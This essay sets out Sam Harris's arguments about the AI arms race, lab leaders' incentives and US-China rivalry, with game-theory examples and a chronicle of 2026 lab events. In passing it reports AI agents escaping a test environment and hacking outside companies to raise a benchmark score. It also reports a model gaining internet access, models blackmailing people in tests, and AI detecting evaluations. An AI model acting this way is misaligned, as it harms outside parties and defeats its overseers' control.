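# Sam Harris on the AI arms race, China and the incentives of AI labs

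## Why Harris thinks a race makes careful AI development unlikely

Sam Harris (born 1967) is an American writer and neuroscientist who became known as a critic of religion and hosts the podcast *Making Sense*. Since the mid-2010s he has also warned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. He expects people to build it during an AI arms race, in which companies or nations compete to build the most powerful AI first and each fears what will happen if it slows down alone. The companies are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Harris argues that, under this pressure, the builders will probably reach superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe.

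Harris made this argument in a TED talk in June 2016, but parts of it are older. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, an essay for the website Edge, Harris (2015) asked what Russia or China would do if they learned that a Silicon Valley company was close to superintelligence. Before that, in *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had built a mathematical model of teams that skimp on safety to finish first. They found that more teams, and more enmity between them, can raise the danger. To their surprise, the danger also rises when teams know more about one another.

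### From better machines to a race

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris starts from three assumptions. Intelligence is information processing in physical systems, so machines can have it as well as brains. People will keep improving their machines because intelligence is so valuable. And humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Harris says anyone who accepts these assumptions must expect superintelligence eventually, whatever the rate of progress. Only a disaster bad enough to stop technical work for generations would prevent it. Once machines are smarter than their makers, they will begin to improve themselves, and humans might lose control of this recursive self-improvement.

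Harris fears that a superintelligence whose goals diverged even slightly from human ones would wipe people out without malice, much as a builder who bears ants no ill will destroys the colony living on the site. Researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the challenge of making an AI's goals match human interests and keeping them matched as it grows more capable.

Harris brings up the race in the talk while describing the best case, in which somebody solves the alignment problem at the first attempt and owns a superintelligence that behaves exactly as intended. Such a machine could wage war with unprecedented power, and Harris thinks that even rumours of it could cause "our species to go berserk". Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, takes this to mean that rivals might attack whoever was about to succeed. A safe superintelligence would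 frighten them at least as much as an unsafe one, since it would do what its owner wanted.

Harris later made a narrow argument that racing leads to carelessness. Some people had offered the reassurance that humans would graft AI onto their own brains, so that it could not help sharing their values. Harris answered that building superintelligence alone is probably easier than building it and also completing the neuroscience needed to merge it with human minds. He said that companies and governments will probably see themselves as racing, and that for them "to win this race is to win the world", provided that they do not destroy it in the next moment. It therefore seems likely, he argued, that "whatever is easier to do will get done first".

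The same reasoning applies to other safety measures. Building a powerful system and gathering good evidence that it is safe is at least as hard as building the system alone, so a developer in a hurry will put off gathering the evidence. Developers in a race still have reason to do the safety work that makes a product useful, since a machine that ignores its owner's wishes is of little use to them. But they will neglect slower work, such as searching for faults that would appear only in a far more capable successor. In the 2015 essay, Harris was also pessimistic because he thought the most powerful methods, including recursive self-improvement, were the riskiest.

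The order of events matters to Harris because he thinks people will probably have only one chance to get a superintelligence's starting conditions right, and will not be able to repair it afterwards. He therefore proposed a "Manhattan Project" on avoiding an arms race and on alignment. He is not reassured that superintelligence may be fifty years away, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely.

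### Twenty thousand years in a week

Harris thinks a small lead would matter so much because a machine could think far faster than people. He imagines one no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so he says the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. In a week it would do a million weeks of the team's work, or a little over 19,000 years, which Harris rounds to 20,000. In six months it would do half a million years of work, so he says a six-month lead would put a developer "500,000 years ahead, at a minimum". The figure is a minimum because the calculation gives the machine no advantage except speed. The 2015 essay included the 20,000-year figure but not the six-month comparison.

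Harris infers fast thought from fast circuits. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities replying to the talk, objects that he simply assumes thinking scales with circuit speed. It adds that ideas have to wait for the technology they need. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in antiquity had the metallurgy for strong boilers. Harris's calculation also assumes that the leader runs the machine for the whole six months while the rival gains nothing from it. Above all, it assumes that thinking is what limits progress. But drugs need trials, weapons need factories, and larger AI systems need chips and electricity, and planning a million times faster would not speed these up by the same factor.

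Suppose a research project spends nine tenths of its time on thinking and one tenth on waiting for experiments and deliveries. Even a machine that thought infinitely fast would finish it only ten times sooner, so six months of its work would equal five years of ordinary progress. A five-year lead might still decide a war, so Harris can keep his conclusion without the half-million-year figure. But he would need some other reason to think that such a lead gives lasting control.

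### Does the winner take everything?

Harris calls the situation "winner-take-all", assuming that whoever builds superintelligence first, even by a small margin, gains a lasting and decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a small lead would be enough. (They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans in every mental field.) They picture progress as a series of capability levels. A state with level-30 AI might dominate a state with level-15 AI even if a one-level lead is never enough for dominance. On one view they discuss, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of good weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast AI could produce them.

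A long lead is also hard to keep. Competitors can train models on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation, or they can steal the leader's model. On a five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three, while only level five keeps out a well-resourced state that makes the theft a top priority. A state that expected to lose for good might also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres. The two philosophers leave open whether the leader could instead pull away as AI finds ever more efficient ways to train its successors, and their evidence does not settle the question.

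Some of this supports Harris's worry about rumours, if sabotage is a natural response to falling behind. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) modelled the United States and China as two players and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, although cooperation would have brought the most economic growth. Companies will also race if they only believe the prize is decisive, and they will cut the same corners even if they are wrong.

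### When racing pays

A numerical example, which is not Harris's own, makes the logic of the race easier to check. Two players are each building superintelligence, and each chooses to be careful or to race. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner and 0 to the rival, so an even chance of winning safely is worth 5. If there is a catastrophe, each player loses C. If only one player races, that player wins unless a catastrophe happens first.

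| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff | With C = 5 | With C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10% | 4.5 − 0.1C each | 4 each | 2.5 each |
| One races | 30% | Racer 7 − 0.3C; careful player −0.3C | 5.5 and −1.5 | 1 and −6 |
| Both race | 50% | 2.5 − 0.5C each | 0 each | −7.5 each |

Take C = 5. If the rival is careful, a player gets 5.5 by racing and 4 by being careful. If the rival races, the player gets 0 by racing and −1.5 by being careful. Racing is better either way, so both players race and get 0, though each would have got 4 if both had been careful. This is the race Harris describes, and game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma. It is one kind of coordination problem, in which all would do better by acting together but each has reason not to act alone.

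With C = 20, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival it yields 2.5, compared with 1 for racing, and against a racer it yields −6, compared with −7.5. Even a wholly selfish player who distrusts the other side will therefore be careful. The better choice changes at C = 12.5, because racing adds 2.5 to a player's expected winnings and 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and 20% of 12.5 is 2.5.

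The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the loser of a safe race gets 4 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shares its medicines, the switch point falls from 12.5 to 3.5.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has made similar arguments for years. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, agrees that people are racing but argues that this doesn't show racing is in their interest. In her example, champions who play furious chess at a tournament that gives prizes only for checkers are making a mistake. Her title refers to cities racing their enemies to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing what is inside. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, had already argued that the AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the eventual winner may be the AI itself.

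Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, worked through simple games in which two players choose whether to build AI. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is always better if it carries no risk of doom and never better if doom is certain. At even odds of doom, the best move is to copy the rival. If the rival abstains, building has an expected payoff of −1, against 0 for abstaining. If the rival builds, the expected payoffs are −6 for building and −10 for abstaining. In a more detailed model, Grace found a case with only a 7% chance of doom from unaligned AI in which a player should put everything into safety, even against a rival that puts everything into speed. Half of the safety work carried over to the rival, and that was worth more than the lost chance of winning.

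The worse doom is compared with victory, the smaller the chance of doom needed to make restraint stable. Under a simple rule in the forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough for two players to keep to a mutual pause, provided each trusts the other to do so. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough.

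Trust plays no part in the table above because each racer adds the same 20 points of risk. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that a single racing country creates all the risk. They find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the shared cost. Otherwise, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable. The table gives the same result if a lone racer already brings the risk to 50%. A player facing a racer then adds no danger by racing too, and gains 2.5 however large C is.

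Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the bleakest conclusion from this set-up. Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. A worse disaster therefore does not deter anyone, and it even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss. If Tan is right, Harris's pessimism holds however large C is. But the result assumes that a race is already under way, that the runner-up gets almost nothing, and that one side's restraint does not reduce the danger. Grace's case of shared safety work is a counterexample to the last assumption.

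Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They compare a pause with a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one case, two evenly matched states are in a pure winner-take-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By the paper's formulas, both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best to match the other.

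All these results concern what players should do given the true costs, whereas Harris is predicting what they will do. He can reply that racers underestimate C, the risk, or both. Roussel and colleagues themselves note that states base their decisions on the cost they perceive. Suppose that in the table C is really 20, but each player believes that a racer adds 5 points of risk instead of 20. Racing then looks better for any C below 80, so both players race. Each gets −7.5, but would have got 2.5 if both had been careful.

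So Grace can be right about the racers' interests even if Harris is right about their behaviour. The remedy still depends on why they are racing. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would be tempted to race even with better information. If they have misjudged the danger, they might stop once they understood it, just as people, in Grace's example, don't need a treaty to keep them from eating sand.

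Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is already rising. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But polls and declarations record what people say, and Harris opened his talk with the gap between what people say about a danger and what they feel. He observed that famine frightens people while death by science fiction strikes them as fun, and he admitted that he could not summon the right emotion himself. So a racer might sincerely estimate C at 20 and still act as if it were 5.

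## Why lab leaders who fear AI build it anyway

Before they helped start companies to build AI, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, both said publicly that it might end the world. Sam Harris discussed both men with Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, in episode 469 of *Making Sense* in April 2026. The episode's official page, *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026), lists "the psychology of tech CEOs indifferent to extinction risk" among its topics.

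In the transcript by The Singju Post (2026), Sam Harris says Altman and Musk were once "proper doomers", as worried as anyone, and now lead two of the roughly five companies in the arms race. They and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit. Harris thinks this motive has gone, leaving a "wanton reach for trillions of dollars". He was drawing partly on a magazine profile of Altman he had not finished reading, and in an earlier episode he said he was not close to what happens behind the scenes.

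### The warnings and the numbers

Musk said at MIT in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June, before OpenAI existed, he told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that great companies would appear in the meantime. Tristan Harris quoted this in the episode as "we'll in the meantime make some great companies", which sounds more like a plan than the original did.

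In the episode, Sam Harris also asked what chance someone like Altman would give of AI destroying everything. Tristan Harris answered between 10 and 20% and Sam Harris said 30%, but neither cited a speech or interview as a source. In March 2024 Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at about 10 or 20%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly, which covers more than extinction. A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

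Tristan Harris compared such numbers with the limit for a nuclear reactor. Citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he put that limit at about a one-in-a-million chance of meltdown per year. Most of the AI figures are not annual, but Hubinger's can be converted. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1% a year, or 10,000 times the reactor limit, and a meltdown would kill far fewer people.

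There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate these odds. In Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, the psychologist Steven Pinker discusses where such precise-sounding estimates come from. In a December 2025 episode, transcribed in StationLM's *More From Sam* (2025), Sam Harris had already tried to make his argument independent of that question by setting the true probabilities aside and asking what it reveals about people that they believe such numbers and carry on. Some of the physicists on the Manhattan Project thought that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Harris recalled their estimate as something like one in 10,000, and said that going ahead at 10% would have been shocking. He said the people building AI are telling everyone that "we're in coin-toss land", or at least rolling a single die, which would make the risk about 17%.

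This reply works only if the leaders mean what they say. A leader who has thought hard and arrived at 20% is in the position Sam Harris describes. But when an interviewer presses for a number, a leader may give one they have never used to make a decision.

### Money, rivalry and science fiction

Sam Harris's main explanation is money, and Amodei partly agrees. Quartz reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, called the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap". The financial pressure also extends well beyond the labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, and a record third of American wealth depends on those shares.

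But the money does not show that anyone's motives have changed. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, so even a leader who cared only about safety would have to court investors and sell products to stay at the frontier, and might look the same from outside as a greedy one.

Sam Harris also blames personal rivalry. He described an endless campaign of character assassination between Altman and Musk, and guessed that most of it came from Musk. Tristan Harris added that leaders fear being dominated by whoever wins the AI race. Rivalry can make a leader accept a risk that would otherwise seem too high, rather than lose to a particular person.

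Harris's most unusual explanation is that many of these people read a lot of science fiction and a little Ayn Rand, taught themselves everything else, and ended up with "a very weird set of ethical weights". He said he had met people who were agnostic about whether it would be bad for robots, conscious or not, to replace humanity. Indifference to extinction would explain why someone would race, but it explains much less about Altman or Amodei, who say they want to prevent a catastrophe. Harris did not name anyone at a frontier lab who holds this view, and science fiction has also made plenty of people fear AI.

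### "It would have been done anyway"

Tristan Harris made the other main argument, and Sam Harris answered "Exactly. Well said." In the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, each side could assume that the other did not want everyone to die, and could build some trust on that. With AI, Tristan Harris said, a leader who thinks superintelligence is inevitable feels no guilt about building it, because somebody else would have done so. The leader may even prefer to be the one who builds a fatal machine, since "the end of the world has your logo on it". In the two-player example of the race, this would make a catastrophe less bad for the player who causes it, and so weaken the main reason for restraint.

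Tristan Harris thinks that leaders have subconsciously accepted this ending, which is hard to test. There is better evidence that they believe AI is inevitable. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public in their later court fight. OpenAI was founded about seven months after he sent it.

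Anthropic makes a more careful version of the same case. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Such a lab can study the most capable models, set an example, and tell governments what is coming. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It did not put the model on sale to the public, as a less careful developer might have, but gave companies access so they could look for the flaws.

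The case for a careful lab staying in the race depends on whether its safety work reduces the danger more than its presence increases it by making rivals hurry. Nobody has estimated this well, and the people who judge it are also the ones who would have to give up the company. Every newcomer can make the same argument, as Altman did about Google. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023 with warnings about the existing labs. Each could sincerely expect to be more careful than the others, but the number of racers still grew. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this alone can increase the danger.

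### The people who are not worried

These explanations apply only to people who admit the danger. Sam Harris said he has "no theory of mind" for well-informed people who don't worry about any of AI's risks, including unemployment and the alignment problem. His example was Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who made modern AI possible. Tristan Harris suggested that some of these people are lying, and that others can't see the risks because their salaries depend on not seeing them.

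Sam Harris was nearly as puzzled by Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, who for years gave the alignment problem little credence and is now among the most worried about it. Hinton said he changed his mind because progress was much faster than he had expected. Harris calls this a non sequitur, since the problem was always there. But it is reasonable to worry more about an unsolved problem when there is less time left to solve it.

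A simpler explanation for LeCun and others is that they disagree about what the labs can build. For example, the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI. He shares Sam Harris's low opinion of their leaders, whom he calls "far too weird for us to expect them to ever act reasonably", but not his fear of what they will make. Jerry Kaplan told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that there are limits to what the recent incidents with rogue AI agents showed. On this view, talk of doom makes the product sound more impressive, because only a very powerful machine could destroy the world.

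The events of 2026 have made it hard to maintain the sceptics' claim that the labs exaggerate how capable their systems are. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. The sceptics have a stronger argument about what these capabilities imply, because a model can prove a great theorem, or break into a company while pursuing a score, without wanting power or being able to keep it.

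### Anthropic as a partial exception

Sam Harris thought that Anthropic had "a slightly different ethic", though he had never met Amodei. He mentioned that it had held back Mythos and had withdrawn from a deal with the Pentagon when it could not get the terms it wanted. The company gave something up in both cases. Tristan Harris agreed that Anthropic was the safest of the labs, but pointed out that it kept releasing models after seeing them blackmail people in tests.

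Five months later, an Anthropic researcher rejected the idea that the company was an exception. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He had helped train some of OpenAI's most advanced models and had moved to Anthropic only a few months earlier because of its reputation for safety, according to the reporter Amrith Ramkumar on TPT, a public television station. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. So Anthropic may differ from its rivals in how openly its staff discuss the risk, and in some costly decisions, but not in what it is trying to build.

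### What the labs did in 2026

Sam Harris made these remarks before the labs began to ask for a slower race. On June 4 Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. On July 28 employees of the leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and soon more than 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the signatories wanted the tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.

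The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI research, because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praises this restraint, which let people who disagree about the size of the danger sign the letter. It also meant that the labs lost nothing when employees signed. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Support was higher among senior people, and xAI was conspicuously absent.

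In September Amodei went further and called on the leading developers to leave more time between major advances. Musk agreed within hours, and Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier", as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The three men agreed in public despite their rivalry, but the limits Amodei proposed depend on the whole industry, as Umoh (2026) noted in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, and do not commit Anthropic to slowing down by itself. Amodei also proposed to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. A lab can do this without waiting for its rivals, and it gives up some secrecy but little speed.

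Altman also told Fortune, in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves. OpenAI's conduct partly supports this. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused parts of its frontier development for two weeks, including some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But early in September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards artificial general intelligence. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

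OpenAI gave up more in a second pause. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the pause and new rules that keep frontier training off the live internet. The pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI was responding to an accident in its own systems, where carrying on might have been the greater business risk. Still, the company stopped its most important work without waiting for other labs and remained one of the leaders. The claim that no firm can stop alone is therefore too strong for a pause of this length, though nobody has tested it for six months.

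On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to work together. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A lab at the limit could use more reinforcement learning to make its models more capable without making them better at prediction. Publishing the figures gave rivals some information, but no lab has to give anything up under the limits until the labs agree on them.

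Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that in his personal view the labs should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if the labs press ahead as fast as they can.

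### Greed or a trap

If Sam Harris is right about the money, the leaders' calls for restraint are mostly insincere. If the leaders are instead caught in a coordination problem, they mean what they say but need other labs to act with them. In both cases a lab will keep racing while its rivals do, but its leader should respond differently to rules that bind every lab. A leader who is trapped should welcome such rules because they remove the fear of falling behind, while one who mainly wants money has reason to resist them.

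OpenAI's record on this is mixed. Altman said the company had helped shape the wording of the July petition. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company might oppose state audits because it prefers one national rule. Even so, the alleged opposition is better evidence for Sam Harris's view than the race itself, because an audit that every competitor must pass wouldn't make any of them fall behind the others.

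Each group has asked another to act first. The labs asked Washington to act. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a slower pace. Tristan Harris had described the same pattern in April. People in the labs had told him to get governments to act, and officials in Washington had told him that they could do nothing until the public demanded it.

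Sam Harris's most hopeful remark was that you can count "on one or at most two hands" the people in America whose minds would have to change to solve the coordination problem. By the middle of September, three of the most likely candidates, Amodei, Altman and Musk, had all said that AI development should slow down, but the race went on. Each of them also needs to know that the others will keep to an agreement. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI and signed the petition, warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, so this small group may need permission from officials outside it.

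## Whether the United States should try to beat China

Scott Bessent's reason for not pausing was that China would carry on. Sam Harris gave a similar reason in *Sam Harris* (Harris, 2025), an interview that Big Think released in May 2025, where he said, "I think we need to win the arms race". He also called the incentives behind the race wrong and hoped that the world would eventually find a way out of it.

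### The case for winning

Harris worries about what a hostile totalitarian state would do with "God-like power", so he does not want China to be the first to have a self-improving AI, even an imperfect one, or a robot army. He says an American victory would remove this danger but leave most of the problems with AI unsolved.

He then argues that America cannot opt out, because China will try to build these systems and the weapons that go with them whatever anyone else does. He compares the situation to the nuclear arms race. He also says that opting out would be bad, which he would not need to argue if it were impossible. He probably means that America could stop its own work but not the race, and that stopping would give China the lead.

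The nuclear comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Harris draws from it. Neither superpower won the nuclear arms race. Once each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, extra warheads added little protection, and the two negotiated limits while they were still enemies. If AI is like that, America has to keep up with China but does not have to beat it. Harris's conclusion that America must win depends on the assumption that the winner takes all, which was not true of nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

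Harris also denies that the two sides are morally equal. Some people, he says, want futures that others are right to reject, and would be wrong even if there were billions of them. "We should get powerful AI before those people," he says. But he thinks the real solution is a politically saner world, where America and China cooperate enough that neither has reason to fear the other.

This moral claim compares whole societies, although only a few people would control superintelligence. In December 2025, in the episode that StationLM transcribed, Harris complained about the moral quality of the people making America's decisions about AI, and said that a "kleptocratic" government left them totally unregulated. Those people would be in control if America won. Harris could reply that a democracy, unlike a one-party state, can replace bad leaders. That difference is real, but it would last only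 if the leaders did not use superintelligence to stay in power.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Harris said in the Big Think interview that he had changed his mind about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He used to think they were bad almost by definition, and did not want anyone to turn the most powerful AI into a weapon. He now thinks a machine might judge better than a soldier when to use lethal force. It would still make mistakes, but fewer than "a monkey in the loop". He also expects self-driving cars to make fewer mistakes than human drivers, and thinks that once they are safe enough, people will consider it unethical to drive themselves.

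Harris gave more weight to a second argument, that China will build such weapons and America needs something to counter them. This argument does not depend on the error rate. A country that fears defeat might deploy weapons that make more mistakes than soldiers do, and he did not say whether he would accept that.

In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed simpler autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One is the Phalanx, a large Gatling gun on ships. When too many missiles are coming in for a human to handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them. Few people object to a gun that shoots down missiles. Weapons that choose which people to kill are harder cases, because mistakes are more serious and the right answer is less clear.

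For these cases, Harris's condition does not seem to have been met when Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon. Dario Amodei said at the time that AI systems were "nowhere near reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that nobody had solved the basic unpredictability of AI models. He was speaking in a CBS interview that WNYC's *The Anthropic-Pentagon Standoff* replayed. Harris was talking about weapons that might exist one day, so he could agree with Amodei about the present.

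The comparison with cars has a deeper weakness. Most car crashes are unrelated, so an average error rate is a fair summary of the danger. Thousands of weapons running the same software could all make the same mistake at once, and an enemy would be looking for ways to cause it. A single mistake can also matter more than all the others together. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that America had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report the attack, but he reasoned that a real one would involve far more than five missiles and decided that the system was wrong. A machine that made fewer errors than Petrov on ordinary days could still have been the worse choice that night. Rodriguez tells the story to introduce an interview with Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons.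 Scharre thinks human control over warfare is essential.

Amodei also worried about oversight, because a large army of drones may have no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot at, and so nobody who can refuse an order. Harris fears China having a robot army, but an American president could misuse one too.

In April 2026 Sam Harris still seemed to think that America needed autonomous weapons. In episode 469 of *Making Sense*, Tristan Harris said he had heard Sam Harris on a recent podcast take a realist view of deterrence and argue that a country has to match its adversary's autonomous weapons. Sam Harris does not dispute this in The Singju Post's transcript. Matching an adversary is a less ambitious goal than the one he had in 2025, when he said that America needed to be more powerful, although "match" is Tristan Harris's word.

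### "How do we become slow and careful?"

In the same conversation, Sam Harris said that most people find the logic of the arms race compelling and cannot break free of it. If superintelligence arrives in one step, so that a two-month lead is enough to win the world, and if the winner can control it, then losing to an authoritarian state, above all China, looks unacceptable. Harris asked, "How do we become slow and careful under those conditions?"

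He was partly speaking for other people, and he said only that the world might be in such a situation, not that either supposition was true. But he said for himself that America must not be behind in autonomous military technology or cybersecurity. It is less clear that he still endorses a sprint to superintelligence, as he seemed to in 2025.

His answer in December 2025 had already been more guarded. When his interviewer asked whether he didn't want Sam Altman or the United States to get there first, he began with "No" and talked about leverage. He wanted an alliance of democracies that could threaten China with "a plunge back into poverty" by taking back supply chains, and some way to "hit the stop button". A country that wants leverage still has reason to stay ahead, but its goal is to bring its rival to an agreement, which doesn't require building superintelligence first.

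### The race that America already won

When Sam Harris asked how to become slow and careful, Tristan Harris asked in return how likely it was that America would control such an AI. Sam Harris then gave an example that he credited to Tristan Harris. America was first with social media, and if that was an arms race that America won, he asked, "What exactly did we win?" Tristan Harris replied that America had built a psychological bazooka, failed to govern it, and "blew off our own brain". He thinks countries are really competing to govern powerful technology well, and the country that builds it first can still lose.

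He contrasted this with China, where he said social media apps lock out young users from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. He did not want America to copy these rules, but they suggest that a government can limit the harm from a technology it did not invent.

The example is good evidence that a country can be first without benefiting, but weaker evidence that being second is safe. American platforms spread to countries that had never tried to win the race, and Australia, France and others are now banning them for children or planning to. Sam Harris also fears that AI could give its inventor the power to disarm everyone else, which social media did not do. A country could use superintelligence to dominate the world even if it governed the technology badly at home.

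### What victory would be worth

Tristan Harris's question about control is a more basic objection to the two-month argument. He said AI systems were getting better at hacking and at noticing when someone was testing them, and that the race was ruling out the slower pace at which people might learn to control them. "In the race between the US and China, AI will win," he said, borrowing a comparison from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. After the Romans left, the weakened Britons hired Saxon mercenaries to fight their enemies, and the Saxons took over.

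A defender of racing can reply that an uncontrolled Chinese superintelligence would kill Americans too. If China will rush regardless, American caution removes only part of the danger. Whether that reduction justifies the risk of China winning depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a builder that hurries has a 30% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a careful builder has a 10% chance. China hurries whatever America does. America has a 60% chance of being first if it is careful and a 90% chance if it hurries. A controlled American superintelligence scores 100, extinction scores 0, and a controlled Chinese superintelligence scores V.

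| America's choice | American success | Chinese success | Extinction | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54% | 28% | 18% | 54 + 0.28V |
| Hurried | 63% | 7% | 30% | 63 + 0.07V |

Hurrying is better only if V is below about 43. Someone who thinks life under a Chinese superintelligence would be nearly as bad as extinction should therefore hurry, but someone who thinks it would be half as good as life under an American one should be careful, even if they strongly prefer that America win. Harris says that the Chinese future is worse and that Americans are right not to want it, but he would also have to say how much worse for the argument to work.

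*The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous. The paper accepts that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A state about to lose the race would then have strong reason to attack before its rival finished, and both states would have reason to neglect control of the superintelligence. Whoever won would also have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

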